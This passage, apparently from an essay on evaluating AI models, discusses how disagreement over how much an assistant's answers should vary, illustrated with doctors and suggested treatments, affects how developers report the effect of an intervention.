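A deeper objection is that people disagree about how much a model's answers should vary. One doctor may want an assistant to recommend the standard treatment every time, while another wants it to offer several. The tests can't settle that disagreement, but they can show whether it matters. Both doctors would object to a wrong dose, and both can accept the same count of the treatments the assistant suggests. They disagree only about whether a fall in that count is an improvement.

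The developer can then report the verdict under each standard, as with intervention B. Surveys of human answers can supply a baseline, but someone has to decide whose answers to use and whether a model should imitate them. Choosing the standard before seeing the results at least prevents the developer from picking the one that makes the intervention look best. If the assistant's future users can't agree on a standard, the developer can report that the effective number of treatments fell from 4.0 to 1.5 without calling the change robustness or collapse.
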